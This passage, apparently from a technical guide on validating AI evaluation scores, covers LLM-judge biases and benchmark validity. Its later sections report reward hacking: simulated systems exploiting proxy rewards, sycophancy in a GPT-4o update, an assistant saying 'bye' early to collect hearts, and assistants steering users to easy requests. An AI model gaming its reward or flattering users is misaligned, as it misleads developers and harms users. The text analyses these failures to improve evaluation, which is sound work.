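2. That figure should be higher than the correlation between different qualities measured by different methods. It is, but only by 0.45 to 0.35.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different qualities measured by the same method. Here the matrix fails, because 0.45 is far below 0.80.
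4. The qualities should show the same pattern of correlations whichever method is used. This check needs at least three qualities.

The judge's helpfulness ratings correlate much more strongly with its own accuracy ratings than with users' helpfulness ratings. This is a method effect. Helpfulness and accuracy correlate at 0.80 when both ratings come from the same method and at 0.35 when they come from different methods, so the size of the effect is 0.45. If the two methods share no biases, about 45 per cent of the variance in each rating comes from the quality being rated, 45 per cent from the method and 10 per cent from random error.

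A developer who used the judge's accuracy ratings as a composite and its helpfulness ratings as the criterion would report a correlation of 0.80. The same composite would have a correlation of only 0.35 with users' helpfulness ratings.

Users and LLM judges may well share some biases, since they read the same responses and a confident tone could raise both sets of ratings. Shared biases would raise every correlation between the two methods, including the 0.45. Campbell and Fiske therefore put more trust in the gap between 0.45 and 0.35, because a bias that affects all four ratings equally would leave it roughly unchanged. The gap is only 0.10, so this matrix provides little evidence that users and the judge can distinguish helpfulness from accuracy.

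The two comparisons also need very different amounts of data. Showing that 0.80 is higher than 0.45 takes about 20 assistants, but showing that 0.45 is higher than 0.35 takes about 130 (author's own calculation, for significance at the 5 per cent level). A developer with fewer assistants can build the matrix from individual conversations instead, though the matrix then describes agreement about responses rather than about which assistant is better.

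Real matrices often look like the invented one. Campbell and Fiske reproduce data from Mayo on 166 people, whose peers rated their intelligence and effort. Objective measures of the two qualities correlated at only 0.10, but the peers' ratings of them correlated at 0.66. The peers' ratings of intelligence correlated 0.46 with the objective measure of intelligence, but they also correlated 0.46 with the objective measure of effort, so the first correlation is not good evidence of validity.

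The comparisons assume that the measures are about equally reliable. Marsh et al. extended the framework to use latent correlations, which estimate how strongly the underlying qualities are related after allowing for measurement error.

### Fifty-six benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same reasoning to published benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labeled each benchmark by what its makers said it measured. Seventeen benchmarks had one of four capability labels, such as reasoning or knowledge, and 39 had one of seven safety labels, such as bias or refusal. They then dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or were too sensitive to answer format, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

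Except in summarisation, capability benchmarks with different labels often correlated as strongly as those with the same label. For example, a reasoning benchmark might correlate as strongly with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark.

Desai and colleagues checked this against answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether giving every model two separate ability scores predicted held-out answers better than giving it one. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a correct answer receives a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. Separate scores raised the AUC by an average of 0.011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 when both were reasoning benchmarks. The reasoning and knowledge labels therefore did not help identify which benchmarks needed separate scores.

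Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those labelled refusal, safety detection or bias often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with others under the same label. Desai and colleagues caution against taking this as evidence that the benchmarks are badly made, because a label like bias covers many kinds of behaviour. But a composite's safety component still depends heavily on which benchmark the developer picks. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests also tended to score badly on answering harmless ones, so a developer who measured safety by refusals alone would reward a habit that users are likely to find unhelpful.

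The scoring method mattered too. Desai and colleagues took benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal and used a regression to predict how strongly each pair would correlate, based on whether the two benchmarks shared a label and whether they shared a format.

| How the researchers divided formats | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared label |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, exact match or LLM judge | 0.28 | 0.14 |
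| LLM judge or anything else | 0.53 | −0.06 |

With the second division, whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge helped predict their correlation, but whether they were said to measure the same thing did not. The judge may not be the whole reason, because judged benchmarks also require longer, more open answers. But the free-response format alone probably does not explain the result, since free responses scored by exact match did not separate cleanly from multiple choice.

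Some benchmarks looked mislabelled. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a question that says Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues compared BBQ's accuracy score with the benchmarks under each label:

relabelling statistic = average |r| with the rival label − average |r| with its own label

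The vertical bars mean that the sign of each correlation is ignored. For BBQ, with reasoning as the rival label, the statistic was 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23), so the score behaved more like a reasoning test than a bias test.

The developer can run the same test on a composite. If the composite had an average correlation of 0.55 with several independent measures of usefulness and 0.75 with several tests of mathematics and coding (invented figures), the statistic would be 0.20, and the score would be better described as a measure of general ability.

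### Taking out general ability

The matrix can't separate general ability from usefulness, because a more capable assistant may earn higher ratings on every quality from every rater. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability either, and that it may explain why the capability labels were so hard to tell apart.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the influence of general ability on safety benchmarks. They standardised the results of 12 capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, the weighted sum that varied most between models, as each model's ability score. This component accounted for 71 per cent of the variance among the chat models. They then correlated the ability score with other benchmarks, all scored so that higher meant better behaviour.

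| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, scored by an LLM judge | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Which responses people prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

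For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated at about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues worried about what they called safetywashing, in which a company trains a bigger model, sees its scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA go up, and advertises the change as progress on safety.

The Chatbot Arena result is the most relevant to a composite for usefulness. A score that measured only general ability would have correlated 0.62 with people's votes, so a correlation of 0.6 would have been no evidence that a composite measured anything more. The models tested are now old and differed greatly in ability, so the correlation could be quite different for today's leading assistants, and a developer would need to measure it again.

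The choice of formula can also let ability affect a component meant to measure something else. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues compared two common ways of scoring it across chat models. The Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error correlated at only 0.20. A composite that already contains accuracy would gain very little from the Brier score.

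Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size from the results of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size predicted. Size is only a rough stand-in for ability, since it explained 12 to 52 per cent of the variance, depending on the task, and some small models are much better trained than others. General ability may therefore still account for much of the remaining correlation.

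Kearns also looked for a few underlying capabilities that would account for the results. Using a standard analysis, Kearns found one dominant factor, which explained 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared and was moderately related to size. Kearns's own model includes size explicitly and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as capability grows. It produced three main factors, which explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size.

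That conclusion seems too strong. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced almost the same three factors, so the curve, not the inclusion of size, appears to have split the dominant factor. Adding size improved the two measures of fit that penalise complexity but worsened the others. Kearns's model also predicted left-out tasks somewhat better than a rival method did, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

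For versions of one assistant that are all the same size, a separate ability score is more useful than the number of parameters. The partial correlation then estimates how closely the composite and usefulness are related among assistants of equal ability:

partial r = (r_cu − r_cg × r_ug) / √((1 − r_cg²)(1 − r_ug²))

Suppose the composite correlates 0.80 with usefulness and 0.90 with general ability, and usefulness correlates 0.85 with general ability (invented figures). The partial correlation between the composite and usefulness, controlling for general ability, is only 0.15.

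This doesn't make the 0.80 spurious. Users may find capable assistants more useful because they are capable, in which case ability is part of the reason the composite works. But the 0.15 means that the composite adds little to an ordinary capability test, which the developer could probably run for less money. It also provides little evidence about whether the composite can identify the more useful of two equally capable versions, and the developer would need data on such versions to test that.

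Controlling for a noisy ability score would remove too little of the effect of ability, just as controlling for ratings of how hot it felt removes too little of the effect of temperature in Westfall and Yarkoni's ice cream example. If the ability score had a reliability of 0.90 instead of 1, the partial correlation would be 0.36 (author's own calculation). An average over many capability tests is therefore a better control than any single test.

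### Whether an LLM judge follows its own criteria

Many composites use an LLM judge that scores several criteria and then gives an overall verdict. Developers can regress the verdict on the criterion scores to test whether the verdict sums up the criteria or depends on something else, such as length.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, ran this test on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests taken from Chatbot Arena. Four LLM judges compared each model's response with a response from a fixed baseline model. In a single pass, they scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style on five-point scales, then gave a verdict on a similar scale. The researchers fitted

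verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + leftover

R² = 1 − variance of the leftover / variance of the verdict

R² is the share of the variance in verdicts that the criterion scores explain. Feuer and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula, with squared terms and products of pairs of scores, that could capture effects such as style counting only when a response was correct.

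| Judge | R², simple formula | R², flexible formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

Under the flexible formula, the criteria explained nearly three-quarters of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only about a tenth in those of DeepSeek without reasoning. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not follow the rubric, the written scoring instructions.

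A low R² can have other causes, though. The judges had instructions to decide for each request how much each criterion should count. A judge that gave most weight to correctness in a physics question and to style in a poem would be following them, but a formula with one set of weights for all requests would fit its verdicts badly. DeepSeek without reasoning also failed to give a usable score about 13 to 17 per cent of the time, and the researchers recorded those cases as no preference. All four judges are old now, so newer ones may do better.

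Random error in the verdicts also lowers R². Before blaming the rubric for a low R², the developer should run the judge twice on the same responses and compare R² with the reliability of the verdicts. If the errors are unrelated to the criterion scores, R² can't be higher than that reliability.

A high R² also doesn't show that the criteria are meaningful. If a judge gave each response one overall score and repeated it for every criterion, R² would be 1. The correlations between the criteria help to detect this. Feuer and colleagues report that most pairs correlated above 0.93. Five criteria that all correlated at 0.93 would provide little more information than one. Their effective dimensionality, the statistic that Sha and Zhao applied to leaderboards, would be only 1.1 (author's own calculation).

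Part of the overlap may come from instructing the judges that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. But scoring the criteria in separate prompts didn't solve the problem. When Feuer and colleagues tried it, the scores changed dramatically while the models' rankings stayed largely the same.

Converting the judgments into Elo ratings made the results look much tidier, with the simple formula explaining 99.8 per cent of the variance and the flexible one explaining all of it. Feuer and colleagues argue that Elo hides the uncertainty in the underlying judgments. They are probably right, but the perfect fit is weak evidence for it, because the flexible formula has 20 terms and a constant, and there were only about a dozen models. If each model's rating was one data point, the formula would have fitted any ratings perfectly (author's own calculation).

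### Length, style and the judge's habits

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al.) gives a reason to check for style in particular. It found that LLM judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with separate measures of safety, knowledge and instruction-following.

The most direct test is to change a response's style while keeping its content the same. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) used a language model to reword and reformat responses without changing their meaning, then measured how far the judges' scores moved. The effect was generally fairly large and varied considerably between judges.

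The developer could do the same with length, for example by cutting 300 of version C's responses in half without removing any facts. If the judge's scores fell and users' ratings did not, the judge would be rewarding length for its own sake. If both fell, the longer versions may have contained explanations that users needed. Length can be a legitimate influence on the score, because wordiness makes an assistant less useful to the users who complain about it.

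Judges also have scoring habits unrelated to the response. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the rating scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. A judge that followed the descriptions would have the same converted score either way. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks and compared the agreement between the two scales with the agreement between two runs on the normal scale. Reversal lowered agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of the 35 judge-benchmark pairs.

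A model that scores consistently when a scale is repeated can still change its scores when the scale is reversed. On a benchmark of summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 98 per cent of the time when Kim and colleagues repeated the normal scale, but only 81 per cent when they reversed it. GPT-5.4 was less consistent on the normal scale, at 86 per cent, but fell only to 82 per cent on the reversed one.

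*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the text of a rubric could predict a judge's scores better than chance, without any information about the response. This could be a sign of bias, but it could also be because some criteria are harder to meet than others, and a sensible judge would give lower scores on those.

A habit that shifts every assistant's score equally leaves a model-level correlation unchanged, so many of these habits matter less than they seem to. But if responses score higher on both the composite and the criterion just for being long, the correlation can be inflated when version C writes at length and version A doesn't. The developer should therefore check whether a habit changes the assistants' ranking as well as their scores.

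### Which controls are worth the money

Each rival explanation needs a different control, and some of them are expensive.

| Rival explanation | Control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Partial correlation with a separate ability score | Running the composite and capability tests on many more assistants |
| Overall impression | Different people rate different qualities | A separate group of raters for each quality |
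| Length and style | Compare responses with the same content but a different length or format | Rewriting the responses and rating them again |
| Shared LLM judge | Use users or another judge for the criterion | A second set of ratings |

A developer could control for ability by running the composite on some of the 53 models that Desai and colleagues tested and taking those models' ability scores from the published results. This would avoid repeating the data collection, which took about 1,050 hours on high-end processors. The developer would still need users' ratings from another source.

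To control for overall impressions, the developer could ask one group of users about helpfulness and another about accuracy. With 400 users per version for each question, the developer would need 4,000 users for the five versions instead of 2,000. The developer could then compare the versions' averages, but not an individual user's two ratings. Users are also poor judges of accuracy in subjects they don't know, so it may be better to pay experts to check a sample of the facts.

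Replacing the judge is a good early check. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that changing the judge can change the scores even when the responses stay the same. If the correlation with the criterion falls sharply under a different judge, it probably depended heavily on the original one. If the correlation holds, the two judges may still share a bias, especially if they were trained on similar data, so a second judge can't fully replace human raters.

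Adding controls to a judge can multiply the number of calls it needs. In a hypothetical evaluation with 1,000 responses from each of the five versions, a judge that scores each response with a single prompt needs 5,000 calls. Asking for five criteria and a verdict in separate prompts would take 30,000. Kim and colleagues recommend averaging scores from the normal and reversed scales, which would double that, and a second judge would double it again, to 120,000. The developer can first try each control on a few hundred responses and drop any that leaves the ranking unchanged.

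*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that checking several criteria in one batch saves money but makes judges less accurate. It also found that taking a majority vote over repeated judgments consistently helps, though each added judgment helps less. Voting can't remove a bias present in every vote.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar propose pulling the scores closer together and adding random noise until a change such as reformatting is unlikely to move them by more than a chosen amount. The adjusted scores had a correlation of 61 to 99 per cent with the original rankings. This limits what anyone can conclude from small differences, but it doesn't correct a biased ranking, because the original rankings contained the bias too.

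The easiest useful addition for the developer of versions A to E is probably a second question, about accuracy as well as helpfulness, for both the surveyed users and the LLM judge. The same conversations then supply all six correlations in a two-by-two matrix, and the developer can check whether the judge's helpfulness ratings correlate more strongly with users' helpfulness ratings than with the judge's own accuracy ratings.

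## Checking whether the score still tracks usefulness after developers optimise it

A composite score that passes all the earlier tests can still mislead developers once they start training new versions of an assistant to raise it. Those tests used assistants that had not been trained to score well on the composite, and such training can change how the score relates to usefulness.

In an invented example, usefulness has a standard deviation of 1 across existing assistants. The score equals usefulness plus a bonus for long responses, which is unrelated to usefulness and has a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between the score and usefulness is

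1 / √(1² + 0.5²) = 0.89

The developer then trains an assistant to raise its score. Writing more is easier than being more useful, so training adds 2 to the length bonus, while the padding lowers usefulness by 0.5. The score rises by 1.5. Among the existing assistants, those that scored 1.5 points higher were on average 1.2 points more useful, so the developer expects a large improvement even though the assistant has become less useful.

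Choosing among existing assistants by score is much safer than training an assistant to score higher. If usefulness and the length bonus both follow a bell curve, the highest scorer of 100 existing assistants would on average be 2.2 standard deviations more useful than the typical one. The most useful of the 100 would on average be 2.5 standard deviations more useful than the typical one, so choosing by score loses little usefulness. Training is riskier because it can produce an assistant unlike any in the original sample. Here it raised the length bonus by four standard deviations.

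Recalculating the correlation after training may not expose the problem. If the developer trained every assistant, and training shifted all their scores by one amount and their usefulness by another, the correlation among the trained assistants would still be 0.89, because adding a constant to either measure does not affect a correlation. Pooling equal numbers of trained and untrained assistants would lower it to 0.59. Comparing one assistant's usefulness before and after training is simpler and shows the loss directly.

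### Rewards that stay correlated while results get worse

Simulations have shown the same pattern. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained systems to control traffic, respond to a pandemic, manage blood glucose and play an Atari game. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earn high rewards. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks, each a flawed substitute for a true reward that the systems never received.

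In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as systems became more capable, and in four of those the fall was sudden. One traffic system's proxy reward was for high average speed, though the real aim was short journeys. Smaller models let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road. This kept the average speed high because the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down, but the stopped car's passengers never arrived.

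Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards, early in training and again when the proxy reward was at its highest. The correlation was lower the second time, but still strongly positive in most cases. A developer who monitored only the correlation could have missed the failure.

### A definition of reward hacking

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turned this pattern into a formal definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy (a policy is a system's way of choosing what to do), which for an assistant could be the current version. A proxy reward counts as correlated with the true reward if their correlation, r, is above zero over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Under this definition, the two rewards can still differ by any amount on behaviour that the base policy never shows.

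Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

average true reward of the optimised version < average true reward of the base version

If usefulness is the true reward, the assistant in the invented example meets this definition, because its usefulness fell by 0.5. An assistant whose score rose by 1.5 while its usefulness rose by 0.1 would not meet it, although the developer would still greatly overestimate how much the assistant had improved.

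The correlation in this definition is across individual responses from one version, so the model-level correlation from a set of assistants can't replace it. Given the response-level correlation, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are in standard deviations of the base version's rewards. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new version's behaviour differs from the old version's. To calculate it, one divides the probability of each response under the new version by its probability under the old one, averages these ratios over the new version's responses, and subtracts 1, so identical versions have a divergence of 0.

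Suppose r is 0.9 and training raises the score by half a standard deviation. If χ² is 0.3, usefulness must rise by at least 0.29 standard deviations. If χ² is 2, usefulness could fall by as much as 0.13 standard deviations (author's own calculations).

The formula shows why departing from familiar behaviour is risky, but it guarantees little for real assistants, because small changes compound over a long response. If training changed each word choice independently, with a χ² of only 0.05 per word, the χ² for a 100-word response would be about 130. The score would then have to rise by about five standard deviations to guarantee any gain in usefulness (author's own calculation).

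Developers already penalise departures from the base version during training, usually with a different measure called KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several penalties in five simulations. The table shows the median true reward in four of them, where higher is better.

| Simulation | Base version | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
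| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chat assistant | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

The chat result is weak evidence about usefulness to people, because the "true" reward was a larger reward model used in place of human judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues found that, with enough training, the chat model could exploit that larger model too.

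### Preparing for the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the earlier experiments chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't normally see. Their own method considers every possible true reward that has the stated correlation with the proxy, and trains the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This gives a tighter limit:

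gain in true reward ≥ r × gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy reward)²)

In the example with a χ² of 0.3, the newer formula raises the guaranteed gain from 0.29 to 0.35. But the guaranteed gain reaches zero at the same divergence under both formulas, about 1.3 here (author's own calculations). The newer formula therefore gives a larger guaranteed gain in cases where the older one already gave one, but doesn't extend the guarantee to any new cases.

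One version of the method is especially relevant to composites because it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. It finds the weights under which the trained system does worst, and a developer could use them to see which component the training had exploited. In the simulations, Liu and colleagues found that both versions of their method improved worst-case results and remained competitive on the true reward. The weighted-sum version did less well when the test included features it had not been given, so it would offer less protection if users cared about something outside the composite.

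The method also needs a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried several and chose the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the simulation. A developer who overestimates r will trust the score too much.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update's training and the checks before release.

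OpenAI trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

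| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers' impressions | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

An A/B test gives some users one version and some another, normally at random, and compares the results. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI also used such clicks in training, so good results on them were weak evidence that the update was better for users, and random assignment can't correct for an outcome measure that rewards flattery.

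OpenAI decided that good test results outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would test for sycophancy before release and let deception or personality problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and sometimes to let volunteers try a version before release. These changes address the failure it described, but the statements include no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the update was or which training change contributed most to the problem.

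### Testing changes instead of assistants

A developer who wants to use a score to improve an assistant needs to know whether changes that raise the score also make the assistant more useful. The direct test is to take many changes, such as new prompts or training methods, and measure how much each one moves the score. The developer then randomly assigns users to the old or new version and measures the difference in the outcome. Each change supplies one data point:

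(new score − old score, new users' average outcome − old users' average outcome)

Medical researchers need this kind of check for surrogate endpoints such as blood test results. For example, a disease might release a protein into the blood, and patients with more of the protein might die sooner. The protein would predict survival well, but a drug that only filtered it out of the blood would improve every patient's test result without affecting the disease. To justify using the protein in place of survival, researchers would have to show across many trials that treatments with larger effects on the protein also have larger effects on survival.

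Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this requirement, called trial-level surrogacy, to AI products. Schultzberg proves that a measure can completely satisfy either trial-level surrogacy or the Prentice criterion, which concerns individual patients within a trial, and fail the other. For example, a treatment might affect survival only through the protein in every trial, but if reducing the protein helped patients in some trials and harmed them in others, doctors could not tell from a drop in the protein whether a new drug worked.

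Schultzberg gives the example of an invented customer-support assistant with 200 past changes. The true correlation between the changes' effects on the score and their effects on users is 0.77, but random error in both measurements lowers the observed correlation to about 0.49. After correcting for this error, the developer can limit the risk that a change released without an experiment fails to help users to at most 10 per cent, by releasing only changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 percentage points. A similar rule rejects changes that lower it by more than 3.02 points. Under these rules, 14 per cent of changes qualify for release and 6 per cent for rejection, so four in five still need an experiment.

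An LLM judge can distort the result in a way that more data won't fix. In Schultzberg's example, a change raises the share of good responses by two points, but the judge recognises 90 per cent of good responses from the old version and only 87 per cent from the new one, so the score falls by 0.25 points.

The past changes also need to resemble the next one. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes in which the score is unrelated to the outcome within each group, but the correlation is 0.90 when the groups are pooled. This could happen if replacing the underlying model greatly improved both score and outcome, while small prompt edits had unrelated effects on the two. The pooled correlation would then not help developers choose between prompts.

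### What companies have found

Few tests on real assistants have been published, and most come from companies studying their own products. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when users of Meta's assistant would give a response a heart, which they do for about one response in 1,000. Across ten versions of the assistant that Meta had not trained directly for hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live A/B tests. With ten data points, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.80 to 0.99 (author's calculation).

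The researchers then trained new versions partly on that prediction. They varied the weight on predicted hearts but kept the weights on helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts still rose when the predicted score rose. But users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and the assistant learned to say goodbye too early. In some conversations, the most heavily trained version said "bye" in every turn. Han and colleagues say their method raises hearts while maintaining helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16 per cent fall in the helpfulness score. That score comes from another reward model, so the real loss to users could be larger or smaller.

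Meta chose hearts because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant in their second week. Like the correlation between the protein and survival, this doesn't establish that training an assistant to attract hearts will keep more users.

In a larger study from Meta, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) began with a raw score that predicts whether a user will return within six hours. Their composite combines it with three other pieces of information, including whether the new version is in a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. They froze the formula, then compared its predictions with seven-day engagement in eight later experiments, with 113 comparisons between versions.

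| Versions compared | Score | Clear predictions | Confirmed | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers (35 comparisons) | Raw | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| | Composite | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Same tier (78 comparisons) | Raw | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| | Composite | 42 | 25 | 0 |

The experiment showed no clear effect in the remaining cases. The composite did far better overall, but almost all of the improvement came from comparisons between tiers. An earlier batch of experiments showed that the tier information corrected the direction in those comparisons. Meta uses the composite mainly to choose between training checkpoints and between prompts. Most of these comparisons are within a tier, where the composite's advantage over the raw score could be due to chance.

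The new composite still did better than Meta's alternatives. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, Li and colleagues scored several tools by F1, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of real effects found. The composite scored 72 per cent, while five other tools in use at Meta, a mix of model-based judges and rule-based checks, scored between 0 and 47 per cent. Developers therefore can't assume that a plausible offline test predicts what users will do.

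These results measure engagement, which the researchers warn is not the same as welfare. A user may return within six hours because the assistant was useful or because it failed to solve the problem. The researchers also decided to separate the tiers only after seeing the outcomes, although the predictions came first.

The Brazilian bank Nubank checked its offline scores against outcomes closer to usefulness. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, report a strong correlation between those scores and live results for an assistant that handles card deliveries. In A/B tests, the assistant raised customers' Net Promoter Score by 37 points and the share of problems solved without human staff by 29 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues note that an assistant can raise satisfaction by passing difficult cases and frustrated customers to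 humans, so that only easy cases count towards its rating. That can't easily explain the rise in satisfaction here, because the assistant also solved more problems itself.

Schultzberg's test on real data, which used news headlines, had a less encouraging result. An LLM judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the corrected correlation was only about 0.15. Clear headlines may give people less reason to click, so the result shows a mismatch between score and outcome more than a general weakness of LLM judges. The release rule was still safe, because it required an unreachable gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale and so sent every change to an experiment.

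### When a better assistant gets harder questions

Randomised experiments can also mislead if the outcome is success per request, because users change what they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with an invented email-writing task. Two assistants each produce a usable draft for 90 per cent of routine requests, but the old one succeeds on 30 per cent of difficult requests and the new one on 70 per cent. The new assistant's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages users to trust it with harder requests.

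In the experiment, everyone starts with a routine request. Of 100 users per assistant, 90 continue to a second request. With the old assistant, 80 of these requests are routine and 10 difficult. With the new one, 10 are routine and 80 difficult. The success rates in the second round are

old: (80 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3) / 90 = 83.3%

new: (10 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.7) / 90 = 72.2%

The new assistant is at least as good at both kinds of task but looks worse overall. An offline test that gave both assistants the same requests would have ranked them correctly. An assistant can also raise its success rate without getting better, by steering users towards easy requests.

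Developers can guard against this by reporting success separately for each kind of request, along with how often users made each kind. They can also ask users after a week or two how much the assistant helps them overall. This measure is less vulnerable because it gives the assistant credit for help with tasks that users wouldn't previously have tried. But users who attempt harder tasks may also come to expect more, and so rate the assistant lower.

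### A routine for the developer

The developer of versions A to E doesn't have enough past changes to release new versions on the score alone. Five successive versions provide only four changes. In Schultzberg's simulations, even 100 past changes left a one-in-five chance that the release rule would exceed its intended error rate of 5 per cent. The developer can still use the composite to decide which versions deserve an experiment, with the following routine:

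1. Reserve one outcome, such as the survey question about usefulness, for testing. Don't use it as a training reward, to set the weights or to choose prompts.
2. Before each experiment, record how much the composite and every component changed.
3. Randomly assign users to the new version or the current one, and compare their answers to the reserved question.
4. Repeat the experiment after any major change, such as a new underlying model, reward signal or LLM judge.
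5. Set a limit on how far each component may fall, whatever happens to the total.

With 400 users per version and a standard deviation of 20, the experiment would detect a four-point fall in usefulness about 80 per cent of the time, but a two-point fall only about 30 per cent of the time (author's own calculation). Several small losses in a row could therefore go unnoticed. Comparing the current version with one from a year earlier, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would help catch them.

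If the developer collects enough evidence to release some changes without an experiment, it should still test a random sample of those changes in one. Otherwise it would stop learning whether high scores lead to better outcomes. If a fifth of the approved changes did no good, a random sample of three would include at least one such change about half the time, and a sample of ten would do so about 89 per cent of the time (author's own calculation).

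Suppose training raises version D's helpfulness from 90 to 98 and lowers its accuracy from 80 to 68. The composite rises from 85 to 86.6, but a component limit that allows accuracy to fall by no more than three points would block the release. Han and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard during training, rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score.

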